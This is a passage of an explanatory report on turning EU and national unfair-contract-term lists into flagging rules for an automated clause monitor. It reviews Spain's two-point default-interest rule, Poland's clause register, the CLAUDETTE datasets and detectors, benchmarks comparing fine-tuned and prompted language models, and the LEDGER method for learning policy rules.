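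Item (e) is harder because the clause contains nothing to compare the sum with. A dentist who charges €50 for a missed appointment may lose more than that if the chair stays empty, or almost nothing if another patient takes the slot. "Inappropriately" in item (b) is even vaguer because it doesn't specify what to measure.

The two items on one-sided changes both require a valid reason, but only item (j), which covers changes to the contract's terms, requires the contract to specify that reason. Item (k) covers changes to the product. A power to make changes "for any valid reason" would therefore match item (j) but probably not item (k).

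### Exceptions for termination, changes and price rises

Paragraph 2 of the Annex narrows items (g), (j) and (l). Under item (g), a trader normally needs serious grounds to end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice. A supplier of financial services needs only a valid reason, as long as it must inform the customer immediately. So the same termination clause could match item (g) in a gym's contract but not in a bank's.

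Item (j) has a similar exception for financial services. A bank may keep the power to change interest or charges without notice for a valid reason, if it has to tell customers at the earliest opportunity and they can leave at once. Any trader may keep the power to change the conditions of an open-ended contract, if it has to give customers reasonable notice and they can leave.

The exception to item (l) covers lawful price indexation if the contract explicitly describes how the price will vary. "The fee rises each January by the official inflation rate" would qualify, but "The fee rises in line with our costs" would not, because the customer cannot work out the increase. None of the three items applies to foreign-currency sales, securities, or products whose price follows a market rate the trader does not control.

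To apply these exceptions, a monitor needs information about the trader's line of business, how long the contract lasts, and who controls any index the contract uses. This information is often elsewhere in the contract or outside it.

A clause within an exception can still fail the general test, because notice and a right to leave were not, in principle, enough in *RWE Vertrieb*. An exception should therefore cancel only the item's flag, and the monitor should still apply the general questions to the clause.

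### The same clause on different national lists

The Directive sets only a minimum standard, and several member states have given their own lists more force. As a result, the same clause can match a list in every country but have different legal results.

The German Civil Code has two lists of prohibited standard terms. The prohibitions in section 309 leave the judge no room for evaluation. One bans terms that let the seller raise the price of goods due within four months of the contract, except under continuing contracts such as subscriptions. The prohibitions in section 308 contain evaluative words, such as "unreasonably" in the ban on unreasonably long periods for accepting an order. A court has to apply those words to decide whether a clause matches, but a clause that matches is ineffective.

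The Dutch Civil Code has a black list of terms in Article 6:236 and a grey list in Article 6:237. Dutch law presumes that terms on the grey list are unfair, but the trader can rebut the presumption. The grey list includes terms that let the trader supply something materially different from what it promised, unless the customer may then end the contract. In the Netherlands, the app provider's unrestricted power to remove the offline maps would probably be presumed unfair, whereas under the Annex alone it would only be suspect.

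Ireland's Consumer Rights Act 2022 also has both kinds of list. The *Guide to Unfair Terms in Contracts* from the CCPC, the Irish consumer regulator, describes nine kinds of term that are always unfair. They include some that are only suspect under the Directive, such as an exclusive right to interpret the contract and the shifted burden of proof in *Lovasné Tóth*. Another is a shorter notice period for the business than for the consumer, which a monitor can detect by comparing two numbers. The exemption for core terms does not cover a term on either list, so a monitor for Irish contracts should check the lists first.

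The guide is less reliable as a source of exact rules. It describes grey-listed terms as possibly unfair, but the extract from the Act in legalguide.ie's *Unfair Terms Issues* uses the stronger phrase "presumed to be unfair". The guide's black list mentions death or "serious injury", while section 132 of the Act covers any personal injury. A monitor using rules copied from the guide might therefore fail to flag a clause that limits liability for a sprained wrist.

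The UK regulator's guidance on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, the CMA's *Unfair contract terms* (2026), separates prohibited terms from terms that need a fairness assessment. Traders can never use prohibited terms with consumers, such as a term that excludes liability for death or injury caused by negligence. The Act's grey list has the same force as the Annex, and the CMA decides case by case. The British provisions also cover individually negotiated terms, so a monitor applying them does not need to check whether the consumer could influence the term.

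The legal force of a match suggests how a monitor should respond:

| Force of a match | Lists | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair in all circumstances | German section 309; Dutch black list; Irish section 132; UK prohibited terms | Flag always |
| Ineffective once the evaluative words apply | German section 308 | Examine whether the clause matches, and flag it if so |
| Presumed unfair | Dutch grey list; Irish section 133 | Flag unless an exception is shown |
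| May be unfair | The Annex; UK grey list | Examine further |

If a term is marked "flag always", the monitor can skip the fairness assessment, but it still has to establish that the contract is between a trader and a consumer and that the list is part of the law that governs the contract. For terms that are presumed unfair, the specification should also state who has to show that the exception applies. In court the trader has to show this, so the closest equivalent is to keep the flag until whoever drafted the contract supplies the missing fact.

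### Spain's two-point rule

Spain put item (e) on a black list, which means Spanish law always treats a term as unfair if it makes a consumer in default pay a disproportionately high sum. Courts still had to decide which sums were disproportionate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banco Santander* (2018) describes how lower courts used different criteria for default interest on personal loans, so a borrower's outcome depended on which court heard the case.

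Spain's Supreme Court introduced its limit of two percentage points above the loan's ordinary rate in April 2015 and extended it to mortgages that December. To set the limit, the court examined the rules on late payment in several areas of national law and the default rates in loans that consumers had individually negotiated. It concluded that a trader dealing fairly could not expect a consumer to agree to more. In effect, the judges applied the general test once, to a typical loan, and used the result as a rule for other loans.

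One of the two joined cases before the EU court concerned a mortgage of €17,633.70. The ordinary rate was 4.75% and the default rate was 25%, a gap of 20.25 points. The Spanish courts asked whether such an automatic rule was compatible with a Directive that requires judges to consider all the circumstances. The banks replied that lower courts were free to depart from the rule. The Court of Justice assumed that lower courts had to follow it and that nobody could rebut the presumption of unfairness. It still accepted the rule, because a supreme court may set criteria to keep decisions consistent and this one served the Directive's aim of protecting consumers.

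However, the rule can only count against a term. As the Court understood Spanish case law, a judge could still find a default rate unfair when the gap was two points or less, as with the statutory criteria for mortgages. A monitor should treat its numerical limits the same way, flagging a clause when the gap exceeds the limit and applying the general test when it doesn't.

This also reduces the usual problem with sharp limits, which is that people draft terms that only just comply. On a loan at 6%, the Spanish rule catches a default rate of 8.1% but not one of 8%. A lender who exceeds the limit loses the whole increase and collects only the ordinary 6%, so any lender who knows the rule will choose 8% or less. Whether 8% is fair is still a matter of judgement.

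Even a rule with one number needs further definition, such as which date's rates to compare. The mortgage in the case started at an ordinary rate of 5.5%, which later fell to 4.75%. If the default rate had been fixed at 7.5%, the gap would have been exactly two points at the outset and 2.75 points later, with no change to the clause. Article 4(1) refers to the time of the contract, so a monitor should probably use the rates at signing.

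### Poland's register of prohibited clauses

Unlike Spain, which reduced many disputes to one number, Poland collected the disputed clauses themselves. From 2002, the consumer protection office, UOKiK, kept a public register of standard terms that a Warsaw court had found unfair. The register held more than 5,500 clauses on 10 February 2014, according to a think-tank analysis calling for urgent changes to it (Bilski, 2014, *Rejestr klauzul niedozwolonych UOKiK wymaga pilnych zmian*). Almost 650 of these, about 12%, were nearly identical clauses that limited which court could hear a dispute, usually to the one where the trader was based.

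The register contained duplicates because the court ruled on the exact wording in front of it, and that wording was entered even if a similar clause was already there. Entries were listed by date, without reasons. One is a fragment that reads, in translation, "This is possible only if the goods have not been used", with no indication of what "this" was. Another allows a university to expel a student who is more than 60 days late with fees, and Bilski asks whether a limit of 100 days would also be unlawful. There was no procedure for deleting an entry. Some associations searched companies' terms for registered clauses and demanded money in exchange for not suing.

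A monitor that scored each new clause by its similarity to the 5,500 old ones in the register could wrongly flag a generous returns policy that goes beyond what the law requires, because the policy could match the fragment about unused goods. It might also miss a clause that used unfamiliar wording to send customers to a distant court. A team that adds a rule after every mistake its monitor makes could end up with a list much like the register.

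Polish lawyers also disagreed about whether a court's ruling on one trader's terms could bind other traders who had taken no part in the case, as *Extended legal effect of court rulings in unfair contract term cases* (2016) recounts. The question reached the Court of Justice in *Biuro podróży Partner* (2016). UOKiK had fined a travel company 27,127 zlotys, about €6,400, for using terms it considered equivalent to registered ones. The Court allowed such a system provided the company could challenge both the finding of equivalence and the fine in court.

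That court has to decide whether the terms are "materially identical" in all the relevant circumstances, "having regard in particular to their harmful effects for consumers", and may not simply compare the two wordings. FRA's *CJEU C‐119/15 / Judgment* (2016), a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency, reproduces the ruling. Text similarity can therefore help a monitor find a relevant precedent, but someone still has to compare how the two clauses affect the customer. The Court also required a register to have a clear structure and to drop outdated terms promptly, and Poland's register, as Bilski had described it, met neither requirement.

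By then Poland had already decided to close the register. UOKiK (2026) explained in a January letter that a reform act of August 2015 had scheduled the repeal of its legal basis for 17 April 2026. The letter does not give the reasons, but the register's size, its duplicates and the dispute over its legal effect probably all contributed. UOKiK improved the register in the meantime. In January 2019, beinsured.pl's *UOKiK updated the illegal clauses register* (2019) reported a working search function, groupings that followed the Civil Code, and reasons for some entries. The office twice proposed keeping the register for another 20 years so that traders could check their own terms against it, but the legislation passed in May 2025 left the proposal out.

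UOKiK now publishes a database of its own decisions. On 2 December 2026, Rzeczpospolita's *Masz kredyt lub kartę w Alior Banku?* (2026) reported a decision against Alior Bank, which had kept the power to change its contracts without clear reasons or limits. Item (j) addresses this problem, and UOKiK could identify it without finding an old clause with the same wording.

### Three items as flagging rules

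A flagging rule must state its trigger, any exceptions, and the information a monitor needs to apply them. The draft rules below adapt items (a), (j) and (e). They are based on the law, and nobody appears to have tested them.

| Item | Trigger | Exception | Information required |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Injury | The term excludes or limits the trader's liability for death or injury caused by its own act or omission, even if it does not mention injury | Another term clearly preserves that liability | Full contract; governing law |
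| (j) Changes | The trader may change the terms, and the contract specifies no valid reason | The contract is open-ended and requires reasonable notice and a free exit; or one of the financial exceptions applies | Full contract; its duration; the trader's business; governing law |
| (e) Payments on default | A consumer who breaks an obligation must pay interest, a fee or another fixed sum | The sum is no more than the default law would give the trader | Governing law; any statutory rate; for loans, the ordinary and default rates; otherwise, the trader's likely loss |

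The exception in the first rule covers contracts that exclude all liability on one page and restore liability for injury on another. It requires a clear statement because an injured customer would learn nothing useful from "except where the law provides otherwise". If the exception does not apply, the monitor flags an Irish contract at once. Where only the Annex applies, the monitor must examine the clause further, though few such clauses seem likely to pass.

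As an example of the second rule, suppose a streaming service's terms include "We may change these terms at any time". On a monthly rolling contract, this clause triggers the rule. If the service must also give 30 days' notice and lets customers cancel for free, the exception applies and the clause goes back to the general questions. On a twelve-month contract, the same notice and right to cancel would not satisfy the exception, and the flag would stay until the monitor had examined the clause further.

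A term that gives a reason may still need a flag. If the service may change its terms "for operational reasons", the monitor has to judge whether that reason is specific enough. The *Invitel* case (2012) gives some guidance. A Hungarian telephone company had added a fee for customers who paid by money order, without specifying how it would calculate the fee. The Court of Justice directed the national court to check whether the terms explained in plain language the reasons for changing fees or the method of doing so, and whether customers could end the contract. A customer who reads "operational reasons" learns almost nothing about what might change, so the flag should probably stay.

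The third rule gives the quickest answer for the Spanish mortgage at 4.75% with default interest of 25%, because the gap is more than two points. Under another country's law, the monitor would have to examine whether 25% was disproportionately higher than the statutory rate. The dentist's €50 charge has no rate to compare, and the contract is unlikely to show how often another patient takes a missed appointment, so the monitor should answer "unknown" and ask for the dentist's likely loss.

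## Labelling clauses and training a detector

A team that can't write a rule for every suspect clause can have lawyers label real contracts and train a classifier on the labels. The labels then serve as the specification, so the question the lawyers were answering matters a great deal.

The best-known project of this kind is CLAUDETTE, which involves researchers at the European University Institute and the University of Bologna. For their 2019 paper *CLAUDETTE*, Lippi, Pałka and colleagues labelled the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Airbnb, Netflix and Uber. They marked 1,032 of the 12,011 sentences (8.6%) as unfair or potentially unfair. The share ranged from 3.3% in Microsoft's terms to 16.2% in Truecaller's.

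### Nine categories and three degrees

The annotators looked for eight kinds of clause rather than applying the general definition to each sentence from scratch. Five came from *Wanted: a bigger stick*, a 2016 article by the legal scholars Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak about contracts with online service providers. These were clauses on jurisdiction, choice of law, limited liability, termination by the provider and changes by the provider. Lippi and colleagues added arbitration, removal of the customer's content, and "contract by using", under which anyone who uses the service has accepted its terms.

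*AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts* (Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues, 2022) describes a ninth category, for clauses that make the privacy policy part of the contract. Companies introduced these clauses in the weeks around 25 May 2018, when the EU's data protection regulation took effect.

Each label also has a degree: 1 for clearly fair, 2 for potentially unfair and 3 for clearly unfair.

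| Category | Closest legal basis | How the annotators graded it |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | *Océano Grupo*; item (q) | 1 if consumers can sue where they live, otherwise 3 |
| Choice of law | No Annex item | 1 if the law of the consumer's country applies, otherwise 2 |
| Limited liability | Items (a) and (b) | 3 for physical injury, intentional damage or gross negligence; 2 for other broad exclusions; 1 if the clause affirms liability that the provider cannot exclude |
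| Termination | Items (f) and (g) | 3 if the provider needs no reason or gives no notice; 2 if the clause lists reasons |
| Changes | Items (j) and (k) | Always 2 |
| Arbitration | Item (q) | 3 if it takes place abroad or ignores the law; 1 if fully optional; otherwise 2 |
| Content removal | No direct match; item (k) may cover purchased content | 3 if the provider has full discretion or gives no notice; 2 if the clause sets conditions |
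| Contract by using | Item (i), in part | Always 2 |
| Privacy policy included | No Annex item | Always 2 |

Lippi and colleagues cite the Annex for liability and changes, and *Océano Grupo* for jurisdiction. The table's other matches are looser and are based on the wording of the Annex items. Two categories match nothing in the Annex, so their labels depend entirely on the general test.

The grading scheme distinguishes least among clauses that allow changes. Lippi and colleagues explain this by saying that the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on such clauses. It had already decided *Invitel* and *RWE Vertrieb*, which concerned price changes, so the explanation works only for other kinds of change. A clause letting the app provider delete the offline maps for no reason gets a 2, and so does the narrower version that requires stated reasons, notice and a refund, though the narrower one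 would probably pass the legal test.

The annotators had good reason to call clauses "potentially" unfair. According to Lippi and colleagues, a clause is unfair with certainty only once a court or another competent body has said so. Context can also matter, since a right for either side to end the contract may be fair in general but unfair if the customer would lose purchased apps or an email address.

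Most of the labels are of this uncertain kind. *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages* (Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues, 2024) lists the labels by degree for another set of 50 contracts. The English versions have 1,252 labels of degree 2 ("potentially unfair") and 256 of degree 3, so about five in six of the labels that indicate a problem are degree 2. Among liability clauses, only 8 of 498 such labels are degree 3.

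### How far the annotators agreed

Three annotators wrote the CLAUDETTE guidelines together and revised their labels for the 50 contracts several times, partly after looking at an early detector's mistakes. Because they had worked so closely, their agreement on those contracts would have meant little, so two annotators separately labelled ten more using the final guidelines.

The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.871. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If each annotator marked one sentence in ten as unfair, they would agree on 82% of sentences by chance, and a kappa of 0.871 would mean they agreed on about 98%.

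This is very high, but the guidelines had already settled many of the hard questions. Two annotators who know that every change clause gets a 2 will agree whenever they both recognize a change clause. To see how far lawyers agree about the law itself, we need figures from before they settled on a common approach, which two German projects reported.

For *AGB-DE*, Braun and Matthes (2024) collected 3,764 clauses from 93 German consumer contracts. Five lawyers from two consumer organizations labelled a clause "potentially void" if they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it in court. This label is much closer to the legal question than a list of categories is. Two of the lawyers agreed on 76% of a small first sample. All their disagreements were about how to interpret laws or court rulings, not about what a clause meant, and many involved vague legal terms such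 as "unreasonably long" payment deadlines.

The lawyers then agreed on how to read these vague terms and, when in doubt, to choose the interpretation that favoured the consumer. After that, only one lawyer labelled each clause, because a second opinion would have cost too much. Collecting and labelling the data cost about €110,000, or roughly €29 per clause. The lawyers marked 179 clauses (4.8%) as potentially void.

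The rule for doubtful cases makes the labels more consistent, but it also changes what they mean, because a clause on which German courts disagree gets the same label as one that every court would strike down. Braun and Matthes acknowledge that some of their labels would probably not survive in court.

The other project, *AI-Assisted German Employment Contract Review* (Wardas and Matthes, 2025), had two lawyers from one commercial law firm label clauses from employment contracts. They agreed on 72.6% of the first 100 clauses. After discussing a common standard, they labelled 300 new clauses and agreed on 96.4%. The improvement is larger than it looks, because about 80% of the clauses in the finished dataset are valid, so the lawyers would often agree by chance. If both lawyers used the labels in the same proportions as the finished dataset, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose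 from about 0.19 to about 0.89. By that estimate, their initial agreement was only slightly better than chance, even though both were specialists at the same firm applying the same national law.

### What a third label adds

Lawyers labelled each of the 1,094 clauses in the employment dataset valid, unfair or void. A clause is void if it breaks a regulation or if existing case law covers it. A clause is unfair if it seriously disadvantages one side and the lawyers think it has a decent chance of being struck down, but no existing rule or ruling makes it void. All other clauses are valid. The dataset has 875 valid clauses, 149 unfair and 70 void.

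"Unfair" has a different meaning here than in the Directive, which excludes employment contracts and provides that an unfair term does not bind the consumer. But the German Civil Code's rules on standard terms do cover employment contracts, so the lawyers faced a similar mix of precise prohibitions and general standards.

The three-way label separates void clauses, which are already settled in law, from unfair ones, which someone would have to argue about. For example, the lawyers labelled a clause void because it barred an employee from assigning wages, citing section 308 of the Civil Code, which has prohibited such terms since October 2021. Anyone can check that label, and a maintainer knows to revisit it if section 308 changes. An "unfair" label is a prediction by two lawyers that the clause would be found unfair. A monitor trained on both labels could treat a void clause like a black-list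 match and send an unfair one to a lawyer.

Most experiments discard this information. Wardas and Matthes merged void and unfair clauses into one "problematic" class for their first tests, and the CLAUDETTE detectors merge degrees 2 and 3. The November 2026 experiment in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* keeps a different distinction, between procedural and substantive unfairness.

### The 2019 detector

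CLAUDETTE's detector mainly classified one sentence at a time. Lippi and colleagues removed sentences of fewer than five words. Of the 9,414 that remained, 11% were labelled unfair or potentially unfair. Their main tool was the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. The simplest version they used learns a weight for each word and short phrase, and flags a sentence if its weights add up to a high enough total. They developed each system on 49 contracts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every contract had been used as the test.

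The best system combined five classifiers and flagged a sentence if at least three of them did. It had a precision of 83%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 0.81. Flagging every sentence would have given an F1 of 0.22. Two types of neural network did worse than the support vector machines, with F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.70, perhaps because 50 contracts were too few to train them.

On the ten additional contracts, the combined system's recall dropped to 71% and its F1 to 0.74. These are probably better estimates of how it would do on a new contract, since the annotators had used an early detector's mistakes to correct the labels on the first 50.

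Phrases such as "sole discretion", "at any time" and "reserves the" were among the strongest signs of an unfair label, which explains some of the detector's errors. It flagged a sentence in CrowdTangle's terms that disclaimed liability for losses caused by the customer's own failure to meet an obligation, although the annotators had not. Galassi and colleagues later found that similar classifiers flagged clauses allowing users to delete their own content at any time. A classifier that relies on phrases can easily miss which side a clause gives power to, and whether an imbalance is to the consumer's detriment depends on that.

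### More markets and more languages

Lagioia and colleagues extended the corpus to 100 contracts from nine market sectors, such as gaming, travel and health. They found 2,346 of the 21,063 sentences (11.1%) potentially or clearly unfair. They also divided five of the categories into specific practices. The liability category has 18, which differ in, for example, the kind of damage excluded or whether compensation is capped. They rated 14 of these potentially unfair and two clearly unfair, namely excluding liability for injury and for gross negligence. They used the practices to write legal reasons that the system can show with a flag, which gives a reviewer something more specific to check than a category name.

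European consumers also read contracts in many languages, and labelling a new corpus for each one is expensive. Galassi and colleagues took 50 contracts that were available in English, German, Italian and Polish, and compared four approaches using the same simple classifier:

| Approach | German F1 | Italian F1 | Polish F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a new corpus in the target language | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
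| Transfer the English labels to matching sentences | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Translate the English training data | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Translate the new contract into English | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The last row uses Google Translate. Translating the new contract and using the English detector worked at least as well as labelling a whole new corpus, and significantly better for German. But this method requires a good translation. With an older translation system, the F1 scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.54.

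A contract's German version may have different terms from its English version, so translation doesn't solve the legal problem. Spotify's English terms made the privacy policy part of the agreement, while the corresponding German passage left it out. The labels also use one set of European categories for all four languages, so they cannot reflect differences between national laws.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

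Since 2023, researchers have asked whether a general language model could do this work from instructions alone. They usually compare this approach with fine-tuning, which gives an existing model, often a small one such as BERT, further training on labelled clauses.

Members of the CLAUDETTE team ran this comparison on 142 English contracts in *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* (Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned seven BERT-type models and prompted seven openly available language models with the category definitions. The best fine-tuned model had a macro-F1 of 0.78, averaged over the nine categories and the "fair" class. The best prompted model, Qwen-32B, reached 0.72 when the researchers first asked whether a sentence concerned a category, and only then whether it was unfair. Without that first step, the prompted models often flagged sentences unrelated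 to any category. The prompted models also took at least a second per clause, compared with one or two milliseconds for the fine-tuned models.

*Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, October 2025) appears to show a much wider gap between fine-tuned and prompted models. It used the 9,414 sentences from the 2019 corpus. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an F1 of 0.90, while the best prompted model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had 0.58. All five prompted models found around 90% of the unfair clauses, but even o3-mini's precision was only 43%.

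These scores are not comparable. The paper describes a single test set, but its accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that about half of the clauses were unfair in the fine-tuning test and only about 11% in the prompting test. If 11% of the clauses were unfair in both tests, DistilBERT's precision would fall from 90% to about 52% and its F1 to about 0.66, assuming its reported recall and a false-positive rate of about 10%. Fine-tuning's F1 lead over prompting would shrink from 32 points to 8.

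The AGB-DE results show the same effect. Braun and Matthes removed many valid clauses from the dataset, and their best model, a German BERT, had an F1 of 0.54 on this reduced version. On clauses in the original proportions, its F1 was 0.37. GPT-3.5, which they prompted to answer as a consumer lawyer, found 92% of the void clauses in both versions, but it also flagged 237 of the 308 valid clauses in the reduced test set.

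Some of GPT-3.5's errors concerned the early steps of the legal test. It flagged a clause that sent disputes to the seller's local court, although the clause applied only to merchants. For a clause about returning goods, its explanation relied on a rule that German law had dropped in 2014. No model had recall above 25% on liability clauses, although the lawyers found them relatively easy. The legal rule is explicit, but a typical liability clause has several exclusions and exceptions in one sentence, so item (a) may be harder to check in practice than its wording suggests.

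On the employment contracts, prompted models again flagged too many clauses. GPT-4o found 92% of the problematic clauses with a precision of 28%, and it tended to side with the employee without being told to. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did better overall, with an F1 of 0.62. But the test had about 90 clauses, of which only about 13 were problematic, judging by the recall figures, so finding one more of them would raise recall by almost eight percentage points.

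A follow-up study, *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas and Matthes, 2025), kept all three labels and tested whether legal material helped models label clauses. The models received no legal text, the full text of relevant laws and rulings, or short guidelines written by lawyers. The guidelines averaged 27 words, while the rulings averaged more than 3,700. The full texts helped moderately, but the guidelines helped much more, bringing the weighted F1 score, which counts larger classes more heavily, to just over 80%.

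There are two reasons to be cautious about that figure. First, calling every clause valid would give a weighted F1 of about 69%, since 697 of the 891 clauses were valid. Second, the lawyers had written the guidelines by grouping the void clauses in this same dataset, so every void clause had a guideline that fitted it. A new contract could easily contain a void clause that no guideline covers. The results for each class also can't be compared with those in the earlier paper, because the later paper reports 112 void clauses and the earlier one reported 70, even though duplicates were removed for the later paper.

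Over-flagging remains a problem in newer models. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) compared four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with the older GPT-4.1. The reasoning models were better at rewriting defective clauses with few unnecessary changes, but had notably lower precision in identifying which clauses were defective. All five models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

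The next table lists the F1 scores for finding problematic clauses. Each row is based on different labels or a different mix of clauses, so ranking the studies by these scores makes little sense.

| Study | Test material | Share labelled as a problem | Best trained model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lippi and colleagues | English terms of service | 11% | 0.81 | Not tested |
| Braun and Matthes | German consumer contracts, original proportions | About 5% | 0.40 | 0.11 |
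| Wardas and Matthes | German employment contracts | About 14% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Juttu and colleagues | English terms of service | About 50% for trained models, 11% for prompted ones | 0.90 | 0.58 |

### What a label leaves out

Even a perfect score on one of these tests would show only that a detector reproduces the annotators' labels. In five of CLAUDETTE's nine categories, the topic alone determines the label. Panarelli and colleagues count 506 clauses on unilateral changes, all labelled unfair, as is every clause on termination, content removal, contract by using and the privacy policy. These five categories account for 56% of the unfair labels in the 142 contracts. A detector can get all of those labels right by recognizing a clause's topic, without assessing good faith or comparing the clause with the default law.

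Labelling single sentences also separates clauses that a judge would read together. Dropbox's terms sent disputes to courts in San Francisco, and the next paragraph exempted consumers whose own law lets them sue at home. The annotators marked the first part clearly unfair and the second clearly fair. Read together, the two probably leave a customer in Spain free to sue at home. Lippi and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest using more context. *A dataset on the contents of 100 terms of service* (Pałka, Pałosz and colleagues, 2024) labels each contract as a whole, recording the presence and quality of its clauses on remedies, disputes and changes, which makes it easier to take an exception into account.

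The annotators also usually lacked facts from outside the contract, such as what the company told its customers and which national rules applied. The AGB-DE lawyers at least had one country's law in mind, but they too worked from published contracts. Lagioia and colleagues describe a trained system as one that "generates its own concept of unfairness" from its examples, so if the examples leave out these facts, the concept will as well.

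CLAUDETTE's designers could fairly answer that they never meant it to replace a court. The detector is meant to automate only the second of four steps before a legal challenge: choosing the documents, searching them for potentially unfair clauses, assessing those clauses legally, and preparing the case. An average contract in the 2019 corpus has about 240 sentences, about 21 of them labelled unfair. At the reported precision and recall, a lawyer would read about 20 flagged sentences instead of all 240. Of those 20, 16 or 17 would be labelled unfair, and the lawyer would miss about four others that are. The lawyer can quickly dismiss a harmless clause such as the narrow power over the maps.

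This is a good answer for a consumer organization with staff lawyers and far more contracts than they can read. But a lawyer who reads only the flagged sentences won't discover what the detector missed, and the reported recall covers only the categories that the annotators looked for. None of the nine categories specifically covers automatic renewal (item (h) of the Annex) or excessive compensation (item (e)). The team also put a version of the detector on a public website, where anyone could paste in a contract and see the suspect sentences highlighted. A customer using it has no lawyer to carry out the third step, and could easily take "potentially unfair" to mean that the clause isn't binding.

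## Giving the written standard to a language model

Labelled contracts are expensive, and a classifier trained on them isn't given the legal test itself. An operator could instead put a written version of the standard into a language model's prompt and start checking clauses the same day. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Sanket Badhe and Priyanka Tiwari measured how well this works and how much a few hundred labelled examples can improve it. They tested three policies, one on consumer contracts and two on hateful or offensive social media posts.

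### A prompt that cites the Directive

The contract prompt tells the model to enforce EU consumer protection policy, cites the Directive by number and defines three classes of clause. A clause is substantively unfair if it creates a significant imbalance by limiting the provider's liability, or by letting the provider end the service, change it or remove the consumer's content. A clause is procedurally unfair if it imposes arbitration, a distant court or a choice of law that doesn't preserve the consumer's home protections, or if it binds people merely because they use the service. Every other clause is compliant.

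These eight grounds are CLAUDETTE's research categories, although the prompt labels them "statutory categories". The Directive contains no such list. The correct answers also come from CLAUDETTE's annotators. The prompt does not mention good faith, individual negotiation, core terms or the national law that governs the contract, so it omits most of the legal test.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast Google model, sorted 350 clauses with its reasoning mode off. It received one clause at a time, without the rest of the contract. Of the 350 clauses, 115 were labeled substantively unfair, 56 procedurally unfair and 179 compliant.

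With the prompt alone, the model had a recall of 94.74% and a precision of 68.64%, counting both kinds of unfairness together. Its macro-F1 over the three classes was 74.89%. Most of its mistakes were false alarms on clauses that resemble unfair ones. It wrongly classed 51.1% of the lawful clauses on liability and the scope of the service as substantively unfair. It made the same error with 29.3% of lawful notices about contract updates, 21.6% of provisions on user conduct, and 17.6% of termination clauses that gave both sides the right to leave.

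Some of these errors come from the model, but the prompt makes others likely. Under the prompt, any unilateral power to modify service features counts as unfair, so the model would probably flag the narrow power over the offline maps as well as the unrestricted one.

### Learning eleven extra rules

Badhe and Tiwari's method, LEDGER, leaves the policy text unchanged and adds a short list of rules that a second model writes. On the contract task, Flash-Lite did all the classifying, and a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote the rules during training. The procedure has six steps:

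1. Flash-Lite classifies 480 labelled training clauses with the policy prompt alone. Comparing its answers with the labels separates its mistakes from the verdicts it already gets right.
2. The program counts false alarms and misses in each section of the policy. False alarms dominated on contracts, so it reserved more of the limited number of rules for exceptions.
3. Argon writes three candidate lists. Each rule has a condition that triggers it and a boundary that states when it does not apply. Within each section of the policy, the exceptions come before the rules that identify violations.
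4. Flash-Lite classifies the training clauses again with the new rules and cites the ones it used. The program counts how many mistakes each rule fixed and how many correct verdicts it spoiled.
5. The program locks a rule if at least 80% of the verdicts that cite it are right, fixes make up at least 80% of its fixes and spoiled verdicts combined, and it doesn't add to the false positives that the program tracks. It deletes rules that go unused or do net harm, and Argon revises the rest after receiving examples of their successes and failures.
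6. The program scores the candidate lists on the training clauses and 200 validation clauses, and keeps the best. The score is macro-F1, minus penalties for extra false positives or a worse result on the weakest class.

After two rounds, the contract list had eleven rules. One exception marks a clause as compliant when it "grants the user the right to terminate their own account". The exception does not apply if the clause also imposes a liability cap or lets the provider terminate unilaterally. Otherwise, a provider could get a harsh termination power marked as compliant by adding a sentence that lets users close their own accounts.

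The rules raised macro-F1 from 74.89% to 86.01%, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores do not overlap. The model judged 300 of the 350 clauses correctly, up from 263. The rules corrected 46 of its errors and introduced 9 new ones. Most of the improvement came from the first draft of the rules, which raised macro-F1 to 83.80%.

Badhe and Tiwari argue that checking exceptions first prevents new rules from overturning correct verdicts. This is plausible, but they report no test of an unordered list on contracts. On one set of social media posts, an unordered list written only from the model's mistakes fixed 89 errors and overturned 96 correct verdicts. In another method, Argon repeatedly rewrote the whole list, working from correct verdicts as well as mistakes. That method fixed 68 errors and overturned 27 correct verdicts, and its macro-F1 was only about one point below LEDGER's.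 Including correct verdicts may therefore matter as much as the order of the rules. The tests of whether learned rules help other models also used only social media posts.

### Rules that fit the labels

The learned rules reflect what CLAUDETTE's annotators counted as unfair, and some of their distinctions have little to do with law. For instance, two of the eleven rules make an exception for section headings. A lawyer would know that a heading isn't an unfair term, but the model needs the exception because the corpus consists of separate sentences and headings.

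Other rules could cause a monitor to depart from the Directive. For example, the rule on liability does not apply to a clause that only disclaims warranties of accuracy or uninterrupted availability. But if customers pay for a service that the provider never has to keep running, they may lose rights they would have under the default law. Item (b) of the Annex covers inappropriate limits on those rights, so a court might well want to examine such a clause.

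The rules on changes have a similar problem. They flag a clause that lets the provider amend its terms, but not one that merely explains the reasons for updates or advises users to cancel if they reject them. Item (j) is stricter because the reason must be valid, and freedom to leave is not enough without reasonable notice.

A lawyer can read and correct these rules, which is hardly possible with the weights of a trained classifier. The model cited a rule for 88% of the test clauses, so a reviewer can usually see which rule to check, but the citation is the model's own report and doesn't prove that the rule produced the verdict. Correcting the warranty exception might lower the monitor's score, because the score measures agreement with the old labels.

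### From the test set to whole contracts

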